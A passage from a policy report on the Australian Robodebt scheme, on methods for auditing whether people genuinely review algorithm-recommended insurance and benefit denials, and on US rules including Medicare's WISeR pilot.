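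American insurers make a similar argument when they attribute reversals to documents that doctors sent late. It can be true, and some Robodebt recipients did clear their names with payslips that Human Services had never seen. But the tribunal often rejected averaged debts because the file held too little evidence, not because the recipient had supplied more. Human Services lacked the payslips largely because it had stopped asking employers for them. Holmes noted that the "best available" evidence is not good enough if it cannot support the decision.

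Social Services misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies and might have exposed the problem. When he asked about the legal basis for averaging in early 2017, the department first withheld 2014 advice from its own lawyers that averaging might not be consistent with the law. It then handed over the advice but falsely explained that Human Services had since changed its plan. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system produced accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers cited that report for the next two years when people questioned the scheme.

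In March 2019 the Ombudsman was about to publish a new report with a section questioning the scheme's legality. He removed the section after Leon told him that the scheme's legal position was "not uncertain". Stuart Robert, who became the responsible minister that year, kept publicly defending the accuracy of the debts. Holmes found that he used statistics he knew could not be right. He told the Commission that ministers had a duty to defend government programs.

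### How two court cases ended the scheme

The tribunal rulings had one indirect effect. In April 2018, after leaving the tribunal, Carney published a journal article criticizing averaging. A tribunal member relied on it in a new ruling, which Human Services finally referred to Social Services. Officials there, who had also read the article, asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In August its lawyers wrote in a draft that the law did not allow this kind of averaging. Social Services paid the bill but never asked for a final version.

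The table shows the main legal warnings and how officials responded to them.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services lawyers said averaging might not fit the law | Human Services removed any mention of averaging from the proposal to the cabinet |
| March 2017 | Carney ruled that averaging was unlawful | Human Services did not appeal and kept averaging |
| July 2017 | The barrister Peter Hanks criticized the scheme at a conference | Musolino sent the head of Human Services a summary, but nobody sought outside advice |
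| August 2018 | Clayton Utz said the law did not allow averaging | Social Services left the advice in draft |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors said averaging could not prove the debt in a Federal Court case | Human Services recalculated the debt and took five months to brief the Solicitor-General |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General agreed that averaging alone could not prove a debt | Human Services told its minister five weeks later |

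The Federal Court case in March 2019 was Madeleine Masterton's. She had asked the court in February to review her debt, and within days Human Services began recalculating it. Its lawyers then told it that it could either defend averaging in court or use other evidence to reduce the debt to zero, in the hope of ending the case. Human Services chose to reduce the debt, so the court did not rule on averaging.

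Deanna Amato filed a similar case in June 2019. By October, an outside barrister had advised Human Services that it had no properly arguable defense to her claim. On November 19, the government announced that it would stop issuing debts based only on averaged tax data. It settled with Amato later that month, and the Federal Court declared that such data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. Carney had ruled on essentially the same point more than two and a half years earlier.

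On the day of the announcement, recipients began a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*. In May 2020, the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on one of the main claims, unjust enrichment. The government then promised to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It refunded A$746 million, and the debts it gave up came to A$1.751 billion in total.

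The government settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. The New Daily's *Gross betrayal* (2023) put the settlement at A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancellations the government had already promised. The new money was A$112 million.

The recipients settled before the Commission revealed what officials had known. In September 2024 their law firm, Gordon Legal, appealed against the settlement. It argued that some senior public servants had known the scheme was unlawful and continued it anyway, according to North Coast Voices' *ROBODEBT STATE OF PLAY IN SEPT 2024* (2024). A year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

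The scheme also lost money. The government had expected it to save A$4.8 billion, but it saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and wind up.

### What later inquiries changed

Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a new federal agency. In June 2024 the commission declined to investigate, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence (The New Daily, *NACC's decision against corruption investigation isn't the end of Robodebt scandal*, 2024). It later reversed that decision and took evidence from more than 40 witnesses (National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026).

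In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). Serena Wilson, a former deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Mark Withnell, a former manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials preparing the cabinet proposal in 2015. The government has released the sealed chapter of Holmes's report, and all the investigations she recommended in it are complete, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*.

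The corruption findings concern what officials told each other and the Ombudsman. They do not cover the failure to act on tribunal rulings, which did not require anyone to lie. To address that failure, Holmes made five recommendations about the tribunal in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). She recommended that both departments have systems for finding significant rulings and bringing them to senior officials, and that Human Services' successor, Services Australia, train its lawyers to take due account of tribunal decisions. She also recommended that the body replacing the AAT publish first-tier welfare decisions involving significant points of law or policy, and that the government restore the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body that had overseen this area of law. Crikey reported that the government had let the Council lapse in the same budget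 that created Robodebt.

The Australian Government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the AAT in October 2024. The law that created the new tribunal requires it to publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for policy. It also re-established the Council.

Publication is probably the most useful of these changes because it does not depend on the agency that lost. Human Services had collected the rulings and sent summaries to its chief counsel, and the law already required Social Services to take account of them. Neither step changed anything while the rulings stayed private, but Carney's published article led to legal advice within months. Even then, officials could leave the advice unfinished because nobody outside the government knew about it. Reversals can correct a system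 only if someone is required to collect, publish and act on them. None of the five recommendations requires an agency that loses on a point of law to appeal or change its practice, so a court case like Amato's may still be needed to force a change.

Holmes also recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, one that would give independent experts access to the rules and algorithms behind them, and a body with the power to audit them. Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation of automated government decisions in March 2026.

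## How could an outsider check that a person reviewed a denial?

Robodebt ended when recipients sued the government and it could not defend its calculation. Most people who lose a benefit never get to court, and an appeal rarely shows what the reviewer did before signing the denial. An outsider needs evidence from before the appeal to check that.

Seven tests help show whether a person reviewed a denial in name only. An insurer or agency could distort the result of any one test, so an auditor would want to combine several.

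### The override rate before denial

The override rate is the easiest test, because the auditor only has to compare the software's recommendations with the final decisions. Knowing how many overrides to expect is harder. A reviewer who overrides 2 percent of recommendations could be perfect if the software is right 98 percent of the time, but misses nearly all the software's mistakes if it is right only half the time.

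A low override rate can be misleading. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. A clerk interviewed each person, entered the answers and could change the profile that the software calculated. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry figures showing that clerks changed 0.58 percent of profiles. Yet 49.3 percent of the clerks had changed a profile at least once.

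The system discouraged changes by requiring clerks to type a justification for each one and warning them on screen that it registered every change. Clerks also had little time. The average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question.

But the clerks had more influence than the 0.58 percent figure reflects, because they chose how to phrase the questions and which preset answers to tick. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so some clerks ticked "too much competition" instead. Clerks also described making sure that homeless people were placed in the group with the least help, whatever their score. Others adjusted the profile to suit what the person wanted, according to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018). An auditor should therefore ask for a record of changes to the inputs as well as to the results. If a care coordinator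 corrects a patient's entry before running a forecast, the override rate doesn't count that use of judgment.

A high override rate doesn't prove that people reviewed the recommendations carefully. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany hiring or lending recommendations from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The professionals followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whichever AI gave it. They overrode the other 45 percent, but this did not prevent discrimination.

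An outsider learns more by comparing how often reviewers override wrong recommendations with how often they override right ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) could make this comparison because of a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff at the county's child welfare hotline use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports to investigate. The fault made some scores too high or too low. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

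Staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a report that the program had flagged for mandatory investigation. They still closed 34 percent of all flagged reports, and 43 percent of those that should not have been flagged. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and 15 percent of the others, so the staff seem to have had good reasons to investigate them.

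The staff still investigated 57 percent of the wrongly flagged reports. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff did this well partly because they could see the original records and had learned the job before the program existed. A medical director who sees only a summary of the file lacks the first advantage, and a recently hired one may lack the second.

The Allegheny study also suggests an inexpensive check. When an insurer finds a fault in its software, an auditor can count how many of the affected cases reviewers had already corrected. The check works only if the insurer admits the fault, which De-Arteaga and colleagues say few organizations do.

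An insurer could raise its override rate without improving review. It could give reviewers a quota of overrides, or let the software propose more denials that are obviously wrong.

### Time spent and records opened

A system can log when a reviewer opens a file, which documents they open and when they sign. These logs are best at showing that review did not happen. Nobody can read a medical record in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly averaged. An average across all requests would hide how long reviewers spend on denials, because it includes easy approvals. Stanford researchers quoted in Becker's Payer Issues' *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say* consider the time spent on denied requests more relevant, and say that insurers have not shared it.

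Long review times are weaker evidence, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. A record of which documents the reviewer opened is harder to fake. The auditor could take a sample of denials, identify the most important document in each, such as the therapist's latest note, and check whether the reviewer opened it before signing. The auditor could also compare review times for long and short files. A reviewer who spends no longer on a 200-page file than on a five-page one probably isn't reading either.

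Regulators should not set a minimum review time, because good tools can make review faster and more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a test on debt lawsuits in which the defendant never responded. Reviewers checked whether each case met the legal requirements, with or without an AI assistant that cited the relevant passages. With the assistant, accuracy rose 5.3 percentage points from roughly 88 percent, errors about the balance owed fell by 62 percent, and review time fell by more than a quarter.

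### Reasons specific to the file

A denial letter should state the facts about the patient that decided the case. For example, "The patient walks 150 feet without help and needs therapy twice a week" is a reason her doctor can check and dispute, while "The patient does not meet the criteria" could appear in any denial letter. An auditor can easily measure how much of the text in an insurer's letters is identical, then check a sample of the remaining text against the patients' files.

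This test has become easier to game, because a language model can write a specific-sounding reason in seconds without anyone reading the file. So the auditor also needs to know who wrote the reason and whether the reviewer changed it.

Using another model to check the letters would not solve the problem. A bad denial letter can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the surgeon's order to put no weight on a broken leg. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that language models checking AI-written clinical notes are poor at noticing what the notes leave out. The researchers tried five kinds of remedy, and none made the models reliable enough to use.

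### Blind re-review of a random sample

In a blind re-review, a qualified person decides the same case again without knowing the first outcome. The sample must include denials that nobody appealed, because appeal statistics give almost no information about them. The physicians who re-read Medicare Advantage denials for HHS OIG's 2022 audit worked on such a sample, but they may have known the original decisions. Unappealed denials are a concern partly because, as health policy researcher Miranda Yaver told Connole, older people with cognitive decline may find it especially hard to appeal.

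The size of a simple random sample depends mainly on the precision the auditor wants:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of denials the auditor expects to be wrong, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95 percent confidence. If p is 13 percent and d is 3 percentage points, the sample size n is 483.

| Share of denials expected to be wrong | Files needed for ±3 points | Files needed for ±5 points |
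|---|---|---|
| 13% | 483 | 174 |
| 30% | 897 | 323 |
| 50% | 1,068 | 385 |

The number of files an auditor needs hardly depends on the total number of denials unless that total is small. The auditor needs about 483 files whether an insurer issues 100,000 denials or 4 million, but 326 if it issues 1,000.

The re-reviewer should see neither the first decision nor the software's forecast. The auditor should also mix in some approved requests, or the re-reviewer will know that every file ended in denial.

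It helps to have a re-reviewer read each file twice, first with only the information the insurer had on the day of the denial, then with everything that has come to light since. If the denial looks wrong only on the second reading, the insurer was missing documents when it made the decision.

Re-reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose 13 percent of denials are wrong, and the re-reviewers recognize 90 percent of those but also call 10 percent of the correct denials wrong. They will report an error rate of 20.4 percent. An auditor who knows those two percentages can calculate the true error rate: (20.4 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 13 percent. The auditor can estimate them by giving the re-reviewers some files on which a panel has already agreed.

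*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that calling a decision biased requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. Medicare's criteria settle many cases, but in others two careful physicians can disagree about whether a patient needs skilled care every day, so there is no agreed answer to compare the denial with.

A re-review of issued denials can show how many were wrong, but not what share of wrong proposed denials the reviewers caught. To estimate that share, the auditor also has to sample the proposed denials that reviewers changed to approvals, which Michigan's re-review left out. If 2,000 wrong denials were issued and reviewers had correctly stopped another 500, they caught 500 of 2,500 errors, or 20 percent.

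At an assumed 45 minutes per file, 483 files would take one physician about nine weeks. An insurer could try to influence the result by withdrawing doubtful denials before the audit or relabeling them as administrative, so the auditor should draw the sample from the full log of requests, without advance notice.

### Seeded test cases

A seeded test case is the most direct way to check whether a reviewer would catch a mistake. The auditor writes a file for an invented patient who clearly qualifies for care and attaches a recommendation to deny it. At least two physicians should agree that the denial would be wrong before the auditor places the file in the reviewer's normal queue. Someone must intercept any letter before it goes out.

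Sixty such cases are enough to detect reviewers who sign denials without checking them. If reviewers catch none of the 60, their true catch rate is probably below 5 percent, because at a 5 percent rate the chance of missing all 60 is only 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 percent. If they catch 12, the true rate could be from about 12 to 32 percent.

Judging each doctor separately takes far more cases. With 60 each, naviHealth's roughly 122 full-time medical directors would need 7,320.

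Even diligent reviewers miss many planted errors. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted mistakes in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Experts checking the ratings disagreed with 44 percent of the mistakes and 10 percent of the correct ratings. But they changed their own rating only 21 percent of the time after seeing a planted mistake, compared with 17 percent after seeing a correct rating. An insurer that tests its reviewers with planted errors should therefore count the decisions they change rather than the doubts they note.

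A wrong recommendation can also mislead people who would otherwise have been right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals making simulated diagnoses, in which wrong advice lowered their accuracy below what they achieved with no advice.

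A low catch rate could therefore mean that reviewers did not read the files, or that they read them and trusted the software too much. To tell these apart, the auditor can attach the recommendation to only half of the test cases, chosen at random. If reviewers do much better without the recommendation, the software is influencing their decisions. Sixty cases in each half would be enough to detect a gap as large as the radiologists', but detecting a difference of 10 points would take nearly 400 in each.

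Planners sometimes assume that reviewers do much better than this. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of case reviews in the US food-benefit program, assumes that reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors that AI flags. Their task is easier, because the software points them toward the error instead of away from it. But the assumed rate affects the result. With both AI and ordinary review, 24 jurisdictions reach the program's target if reviewers correct 60 percent of flagged errors, and 27 do if reviewers correct all of them. Planners could use seeded cases to measure the correction rate instead of assuming it.

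The queue should also contain invented patients who do not qualify. Otherwise, a reviewer who approved everything would get a perfect score.

Seeding is the easiest test to game if the insurer knows about it. Managers can warn staff, and reviewers may spot a test case because the patient has no earlier claims. Running a few cases every week throughout the year makes it harder for the insurer to review carefully only during the test.

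### A recorded reason for each reversal

Yaver proposes that insurers explain every reversal. This would take little extra work, because whoever decides the appeal already knows why they reversed the denial. A useful form would distinguish at least four reasons: a new reviewer disagreed based on the same file, the hospital sent a missing document, the patient's condition changed, or someone corrected a billing code.

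An insurer would be tempted to choose "new document" as the reason for a reversal whenever the hospital had sent anything, even in a case like the CT scan in the 2019 federal sample. An auditor can check a sample of these reversals to see when each document arrived, whether it existed at the time of the denial, and whether it changed the decision.

If an appeal log shows that the reviewer reversed a denial without opening the file, the insurer may have reversed it to avoid independent review. Insurers are unlikely to record that reason themselves. It would also help to record the date of the reversal, since the patient has been waiting for care. According to KFF, the first denial delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average.

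### Reviewers' targets and discipline

A reviewer who has time to read the file and understands it may still not feel free to disagree with the software. Poland's job centers received extra money, which they could pay out as staff bonuses, if they scored well on efficiency. This gave them a financial reason to favor the people most likely to find work, and staff gave those people places in employment programs. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, argues that research has focused on the limits of human attention and neglected influences like these, including policy and how an office is organized.

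An outsider should ask for the targets, bonus rules and disciplinary records of everyone who handles a file, including the coordinators who decide which cases a physician sees. UnitedHealth did not have to produce such records until a judge ordered it to in March 2026.

Targets are easy to remove from written policies, and managers can state them in meetings instead. Records of what happened to staff are harder to fake. Using these records with names replaced by codes, an auditor could check whether reviewers who often overrode the software later received worse evaluations, smaller bonuses or fewer contract renewals. A link would not prove punishment, because a careless reviewer might override the software wrongly and also do other work poorly, but it would help the auditor choose which personnel files to read.

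### Is human review worth checking?

Some critics think requiring human review is a mistake, however well it is audited. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that most research contradicts their assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. People tend to defer to software, and when they do override it, they often do so in the wrong cases. Judges in several American jurisdictions, for example, often detained defendants before trial despite recommendations to release them. Explaining the software's reasoning did not reliably help, and sometimes led people to trust wrong advice more.

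Green thinks the policies therefore do harm, because agencies can adopt a faulty tool on the grounds that a person will supposedly catch its errors, and can blame that person when errors get through. He also criticizes guidance that treats a decision as automated if people agree with the software too often. He argues that an agency should fix or stop using a tool that needs many overrides.

Michigan and Robodebt largely support him, since staff there repeated the software's averaging mistake.

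The Allegheny study is the clearest evidence on the other side, and Green acknowledges that its staff overrode many errors. More recent results are mixed. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared the gender balance of candidates chosen by recruiters with that of an AI system's recommendations. Recruiters choosing among the recommendations scored 0.791 on its fairness measure, which was better than the AI alone (at most 0.699) but slightly worse than recruiters searching without it (0.813). The fairest selections came from the searches recruiters did by hand after looking through the recommendations.

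*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, also describes some judges who outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. Some reviewers' judgments may be worth following even if the average reviewer's are not, and an insurer could use seeded cases to find those reviewers.

Green's example of judges who detain too many people applies only partly to insurance denials. If a medical director's only power over a proposed denial is to approve the care, a bad override costs the insurer money but does not deprive anyone of treatment. His warning about false security still applies, because an insurer can defend a bad forecast by pointing to the physician who signed the denial.

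Green would keep human review rather than leave the software to decide. He proposes that agencies publish a written justification for each tool, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it. The tests described here would supply that evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a framework for deciding what to test, starting with what the task is for, what could go wrong and how much the system does by itself. The Stanford researchers told Becker's Payer Issues that no study has compared wrongful denials in reviews with and without AI.

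### An audit of an invented insurer

Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 nursing facility denials in a year. Patients appeal 1,800, and the insurer reverses 1,710 of those, or 95 percent. An auditor examines the logs and staff records, places 60 wrong denials in the reviewers' queue, and has physicians re-read 200 of the reversed denials and 400 that nobody appealed. The table shows invented results for three explanations of the 95 percent reversal rate.

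| Evidence | Nominal review | Missing documents | Strategic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on a denied file | Seconds | Minutes, longer for long files | Minutes at first, seconds on appeal |
| Seeded errors caught, of 60 | 2 | 25 | 25 |
| Reversed denials, of 200: wrong on the original file | 150 | 20 | 20 |
| Reversed denials, of 200: patient qualified only on later documents | 30 | 160 | 20 |
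| Reversed denials, of 200: patient did not qualify | 20 | 20 | 160 |
| Unappealed denials, of 400: wrong on the original file | 120 | 20 | 20 |
| Usual reason recorded for reversal | Same file, new opinion | New document | Vague or blank |

The split of the 200 reversed denials is the most useful result because it shows what the reversals corrected, but it cannot establish by itself that the review was nominal. If the logs showed that reviewers spent 15 minutes on each file and opened the right notes, the auditor would need another explanation for the 150 misread files. The auditor could check whether the forecast swayed the reviewers by hiding it in half of the seeded cases.

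The 25 seeded errors that reviewers caught came from complete files, so this test would not show whether reviewers deny incomplete requests automatically. The auditor could add a second batch of files, each obviously missing one note, and count how often reviewers ask for it.

Concession and poor review can also occur together. The appeal logs would then match the last column of the table, and the re-read files would match the first.

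A real insurer would probably show a mixture. Suppose that 60 of the 200 reversed denials were wrong on the original file, 100 became wrong once later documents arrived, and 40 were right. Among the 400 unappealed denials, suppose the numbers are 48, 80 and 272, respectively. Scaled up to the full year, and leaving out the 90 denials the insurer upheld on appeal, these counts give about 1,500 misread files and 2,500 cases of missing documents. Reviewers therefore misread the file in about 15 percent of all denials, give or take 3 points. Two thirds of those 1,500 denials were never appealed.

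### Who could run the audit?

A regulator is best placed to check, because it can demand files and choose the sample itself. In Medicare Advantage, CMS could use the June 2024 data to choose where to start. Insurers' denial rates for nursing facility requests ranged from 0.4 to 23 percent that month, according to HHS OIG. A regulator could also send seeded requests through cooperating hospitals, so that the insurer would not know which requests were seeded. It would first have to enroll invented members, and take care to keep their false records out of payment and quality statistics.

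An expert in a lawsuit can see evidence that no regulator routinely collects, such as disciplinary records. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* concludes that expert testimony currently appears to be the only workable way to prove that software unduly influenced a reviewer. Because the denials have already been decided, the expert cannot add test cases to the reviewers' queue, but can re-read old files, study the logs and look for past software faults that reviewers caught or missed. The court also decides what the expert may see. In the UnitedHealth case, the judge refused the plaintiffs' request for nH Predict's data and source code.

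An auditor under contract to the insurer could run all seven tests, since the insurer controls the queue and the logs. But the insurer would be paying for the audit and might choose a lenient auditor or withhold an unfavorable report. It would help if the regulator picked the auditor and both sides published the plan, including what counts as a caught error, before anyone saw the data.

Privacy is a bigger obstacle for some tests than for others. Seeded cases involve no real patients, but re-review requires complete medical records. Removing names does not fully protect a patient with a rare illness and an exact admission date, and the auditor needs those dates to tell which documents arrived late. Re-reviewers could read the files on the insurer's own secure system and take away only their decisions. To examine targets and discipline, the auditor needs a code for each employee but no name,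 at least until a pattern justifies looking further.

The audit's cost would be modest for a large insurer. If reading each of the 600 files twice takes an hour, a second physician repeats both readings for 150 files, and each seeded case takes four hours to write and check, the audit would take 990 hours, about half a year of one physician's time. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is $198,000, roughly what traditional Medicare pays for 12 nursing facility stays. The 10,000 stays the insurer refused would have cost about $160 million at the same average price.

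Auditing would be harder for small programs because they would have to re-read a larger share of their denials. An agency that issues 300 denials a year would have to re-read 186 of them to estimate a 13 percent error rate to within 3 points. Several agencies could share an auditor and pool their files, but the combined error rate might hide a high rate at one office.

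## Do current laws make human review checkable?

An auditor needs logs, files and staff records to run most of those tests, and insurers rarely hand these over unless a law makes them. It therefore matters whether a law on algorithmic denials requires a person to decide, requires a record of what that person did, makes the insurer or agency publish the outcomes, and has someone outside inspect a sample of the decisions.

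Most U.S. and European rules address the first question in some form but are much weaker on the other three. None of the main rules requires an independent expert to re-read a random sample of denials and publish the share that were wrong.

### Federal rules for Medicare Advantage

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base each decision about medical need on the patient's own history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. CMS applied this requirement to software in a memo to insurers, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024). An insurer may use an algorithm to assist with a decision but must make sure it follows the rules, according to National Law Review's *CMS Issues Guidance on Usage of AI in Making Coverage Determinations* (2024). An algorithm that decides from a larger data set instead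 of the patient's own records breaks the rules, AAMC's *CMS Addresses Use of AI by Medicare Advantage Plans* reports.

One of the memo's examples resembles the nH Predict dispute. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need post-acute care, but it may not stop paying because of the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient and find that she no longer qualifies.

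This rule is good but hard to enforce. A medical director who glances at the forecast, opens the file for a few seconds and signs has, at least on paper, not relied on the forecast "alone". The federal rules do not require the insurer to record what the software recommended, which documents the reviewer opened or how long the review took. CMS's audits do not produce an error rate either.

### What insurers must publish

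A separate 2024 rule requires insurers to publish the share of standard requests they approve, the share they deny, and the share of appealed denials they reverse, but not how many denials people appealed. Insurers posted these percentages in March 2026. Without the number of appeals, nobody can calculate the minimum share of denials that were wrong, even assuming that every reversal corrects an error. KFF put the 2025 reversal rate in Medicare Advantage at 67 percent. Under that assumption, at least 1.3 percent of denials were wrong if patients appealed 2 percent of them, and at least 13.4 percent were wrong if patients appealed 20 percent.

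An insurer that reports reversing 0 percent of denials does not have to disclose whether it rejected every appeal or received none. Insurers also do not have to break down their results by service, so they can average a 95 percent reversal rate for nursing facilities with a 36 percent rate for long-term care hospitals. They do not have to give reasons for their appeal decisions either, though those reasons would help distinguish denials caused by misread files from denials caused by missing documents.

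Even the required figures are hard to use. CMS offered a template, but most insurers used their own formats. Some Marketplace insurers published one national figure instead of one for each state. KFF could not find CVS's Marketplace report. It also had to leave out the appeal results of L.A. Care, a Medicaid insurer, because they were not calculated as a share of appealed denials.

CMS has started to fix some of this. In July 2026 it issued a new template for the 2027 reports. A page that people cannot reach by navigating an insurer's website normally will no longer count as public, and CMS now "expects" insurers to include the underlying counts but does not require them. A rule that CMS proposed in 2026 would require the counts, standardize how insurers calculate each percentage, and add the number of requests that stay denied after appeal. It would not require results by type of service.

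The proposed rule would let outsiders calculate the range of possible error rates for each insurer, but it would reveal nothing about the review before the appeal. The Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, a bill before Congress, comes closer because it would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or denied through technology such as AI. But insurers maintain that software never denies anything. Unless the final wording covers denials that software recommended and a person signed, most plans could report zero denials through technology.

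Massachusetts has gone further than the federal government. In 2025 the state made insurers submit counts for each type of service, and it published an analysis in 2026. It then banned prior authorization for many in-network services, including physical therapy, where insurers had received many requests and approved most of them. No comparable data exist for plans in which employers pay workers' medical bills themselves, although most workers with employer coverage are in such plans.

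### Medicare's own test of AI-assisted review

Until this year, doctors seldom needed advance approval to treat patients in traditional Medicare. In January 2026, CMS began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers more than a dozen services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as epidural steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Each state has one technology company that reviews the requests for approval.

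On paper, WISeR comes closer than any other American program to satisfying the four questions. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a clinician to review a request and confirm that it fails Medicare's criteria before the company refuses it. The refusal letter must explain the decision in detail. If a doctor skips prior authorization and bills for the service, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays and must send a log of that review to Medicare's regional claims contractor for audit. In its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS also promises regular audits of the companies' decisions.

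The payment rules work against these safeguards. A company earns nothing for approving a request. For each refusal that stands, CMS pays it 25 percent of the average Medicare payment for the service and any related care, after subtracting a discount for claims CMS would have refused anyway, and adjusts the result for quality. If the average is $4,000 and the discount is 10 percent, the company earns $900 per refusal before the quality adjustment.

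CMS does not pay for refusals that the company or an appeal later reverses, and it pays only once per patient and service, however often the doctor resubmits. The company must pay for every further review. These terms discourage wrong refusals only if doctors contest the refusals. Suppose a company wrongly refuses 100 of these $4,000 requests, and doctors resubmit 60 and win. If each further review costs $100, the company earns $36,000 on the other 40 and spends $6,000 on reviews, for a gain of $30,000, whereas it would have earned nothing by approving all 100.

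CMS can also cut a company's pay for inaccurate or late decisions, demand a corrective plan or end its contract. According to records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, a low quality score reduces payment by only 5 to 10 percent, or $45 to $90 in the example. The threat of losing the contract is probably a stronger deterrent, but only if audits find the errors.

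Ordinary reversal rates will capture little of this. As the law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted, a doctor can appeal only after performing the service and having the claim refused, so many will instead resubmit the request or give up. The company that refused the request also decides the resubmission, and it loses its payment if it approves it. A low reversal rate for resubmissions would therefore be weak evidence that the refusals were sound.

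### What the pilot has produced so far

Two of the six companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. In Texas, the approval rate was 62 percent at first and 84 percent "after human review", according to a Washington Post analysis cited by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine. That means 22 of every 38 initial refusals, or 58 percent, became approvals.

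What the 58 percent means depends on when those 22 changed. If a clinician rejected the software's proposal before any letter went out, it is an override rate and a sign that the reviewers were doing their job. If the doctor had already received a refusal, a clinician was supposed to have reviewed the request by then, so the 58 percent is the rate at which a second review reversed the first.

In letters described in Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, CMS told Virtix in March that it had received complaints about blank or incomplete decision letters, and that the company's "denial patterns" raised questions. Genzeon had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter in New Jersey. In Arizona, CMS learned that Zyter had sent no decision letters. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and had not affected the clinical review. CMS's letters do not show whether any patient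 lost needed care.

The public knows about these letters because EFF sued for them. CMS inspected its contractors and found faults within weeks, but it did not publish what it found. Most regulators of algorithmic denials have done less. The records released by September revealed little about the AI. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) calls for stronger legal limits on automated government decisions. EFF also doubts that reviewers have enough time and authority to override the software, according to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026). CMS answers that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay. The best evidence would be logs showing review times and changed recommendations.

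In November, researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota released the first study of the pilot's effect on care, comparing health records from the six states with records from the rest of the country. *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) reports that patients in the pilot states received 15 percent fewer epidural steroid injections than expected in the first half of 2026, and nearly 20 percent fewer of the other services studied. The gap narrowed after the first three months. The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

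Some of that drop may come from doctors who stopped submitting requests. Without a request, there is no denial, appeal or file for an auditor to re-read. An audit of WISeR would therefore need to sample patients with the relevant condition, as well as the requests doctors made.

Congress may end the WISeR pilot. The Ban AI Denials in Medicare Act, introduced in December 2025, would prohibit WISeR and similar tests. GAO concluded in May 2026 that CMS should have sent the program to Congress for review before starting it. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal the program, but a House committee had already approved a ban on funding it. According to Hanson, the stopgap law that keeps the program running expires on December 11, which gives opponents another chance to end it.

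### State laws

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is the best known of the state laws. It covers insurers' use of "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to review care. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary, and that person must consider the patient's history and circumstances. The software must use the patient's own information, not just data about groups.

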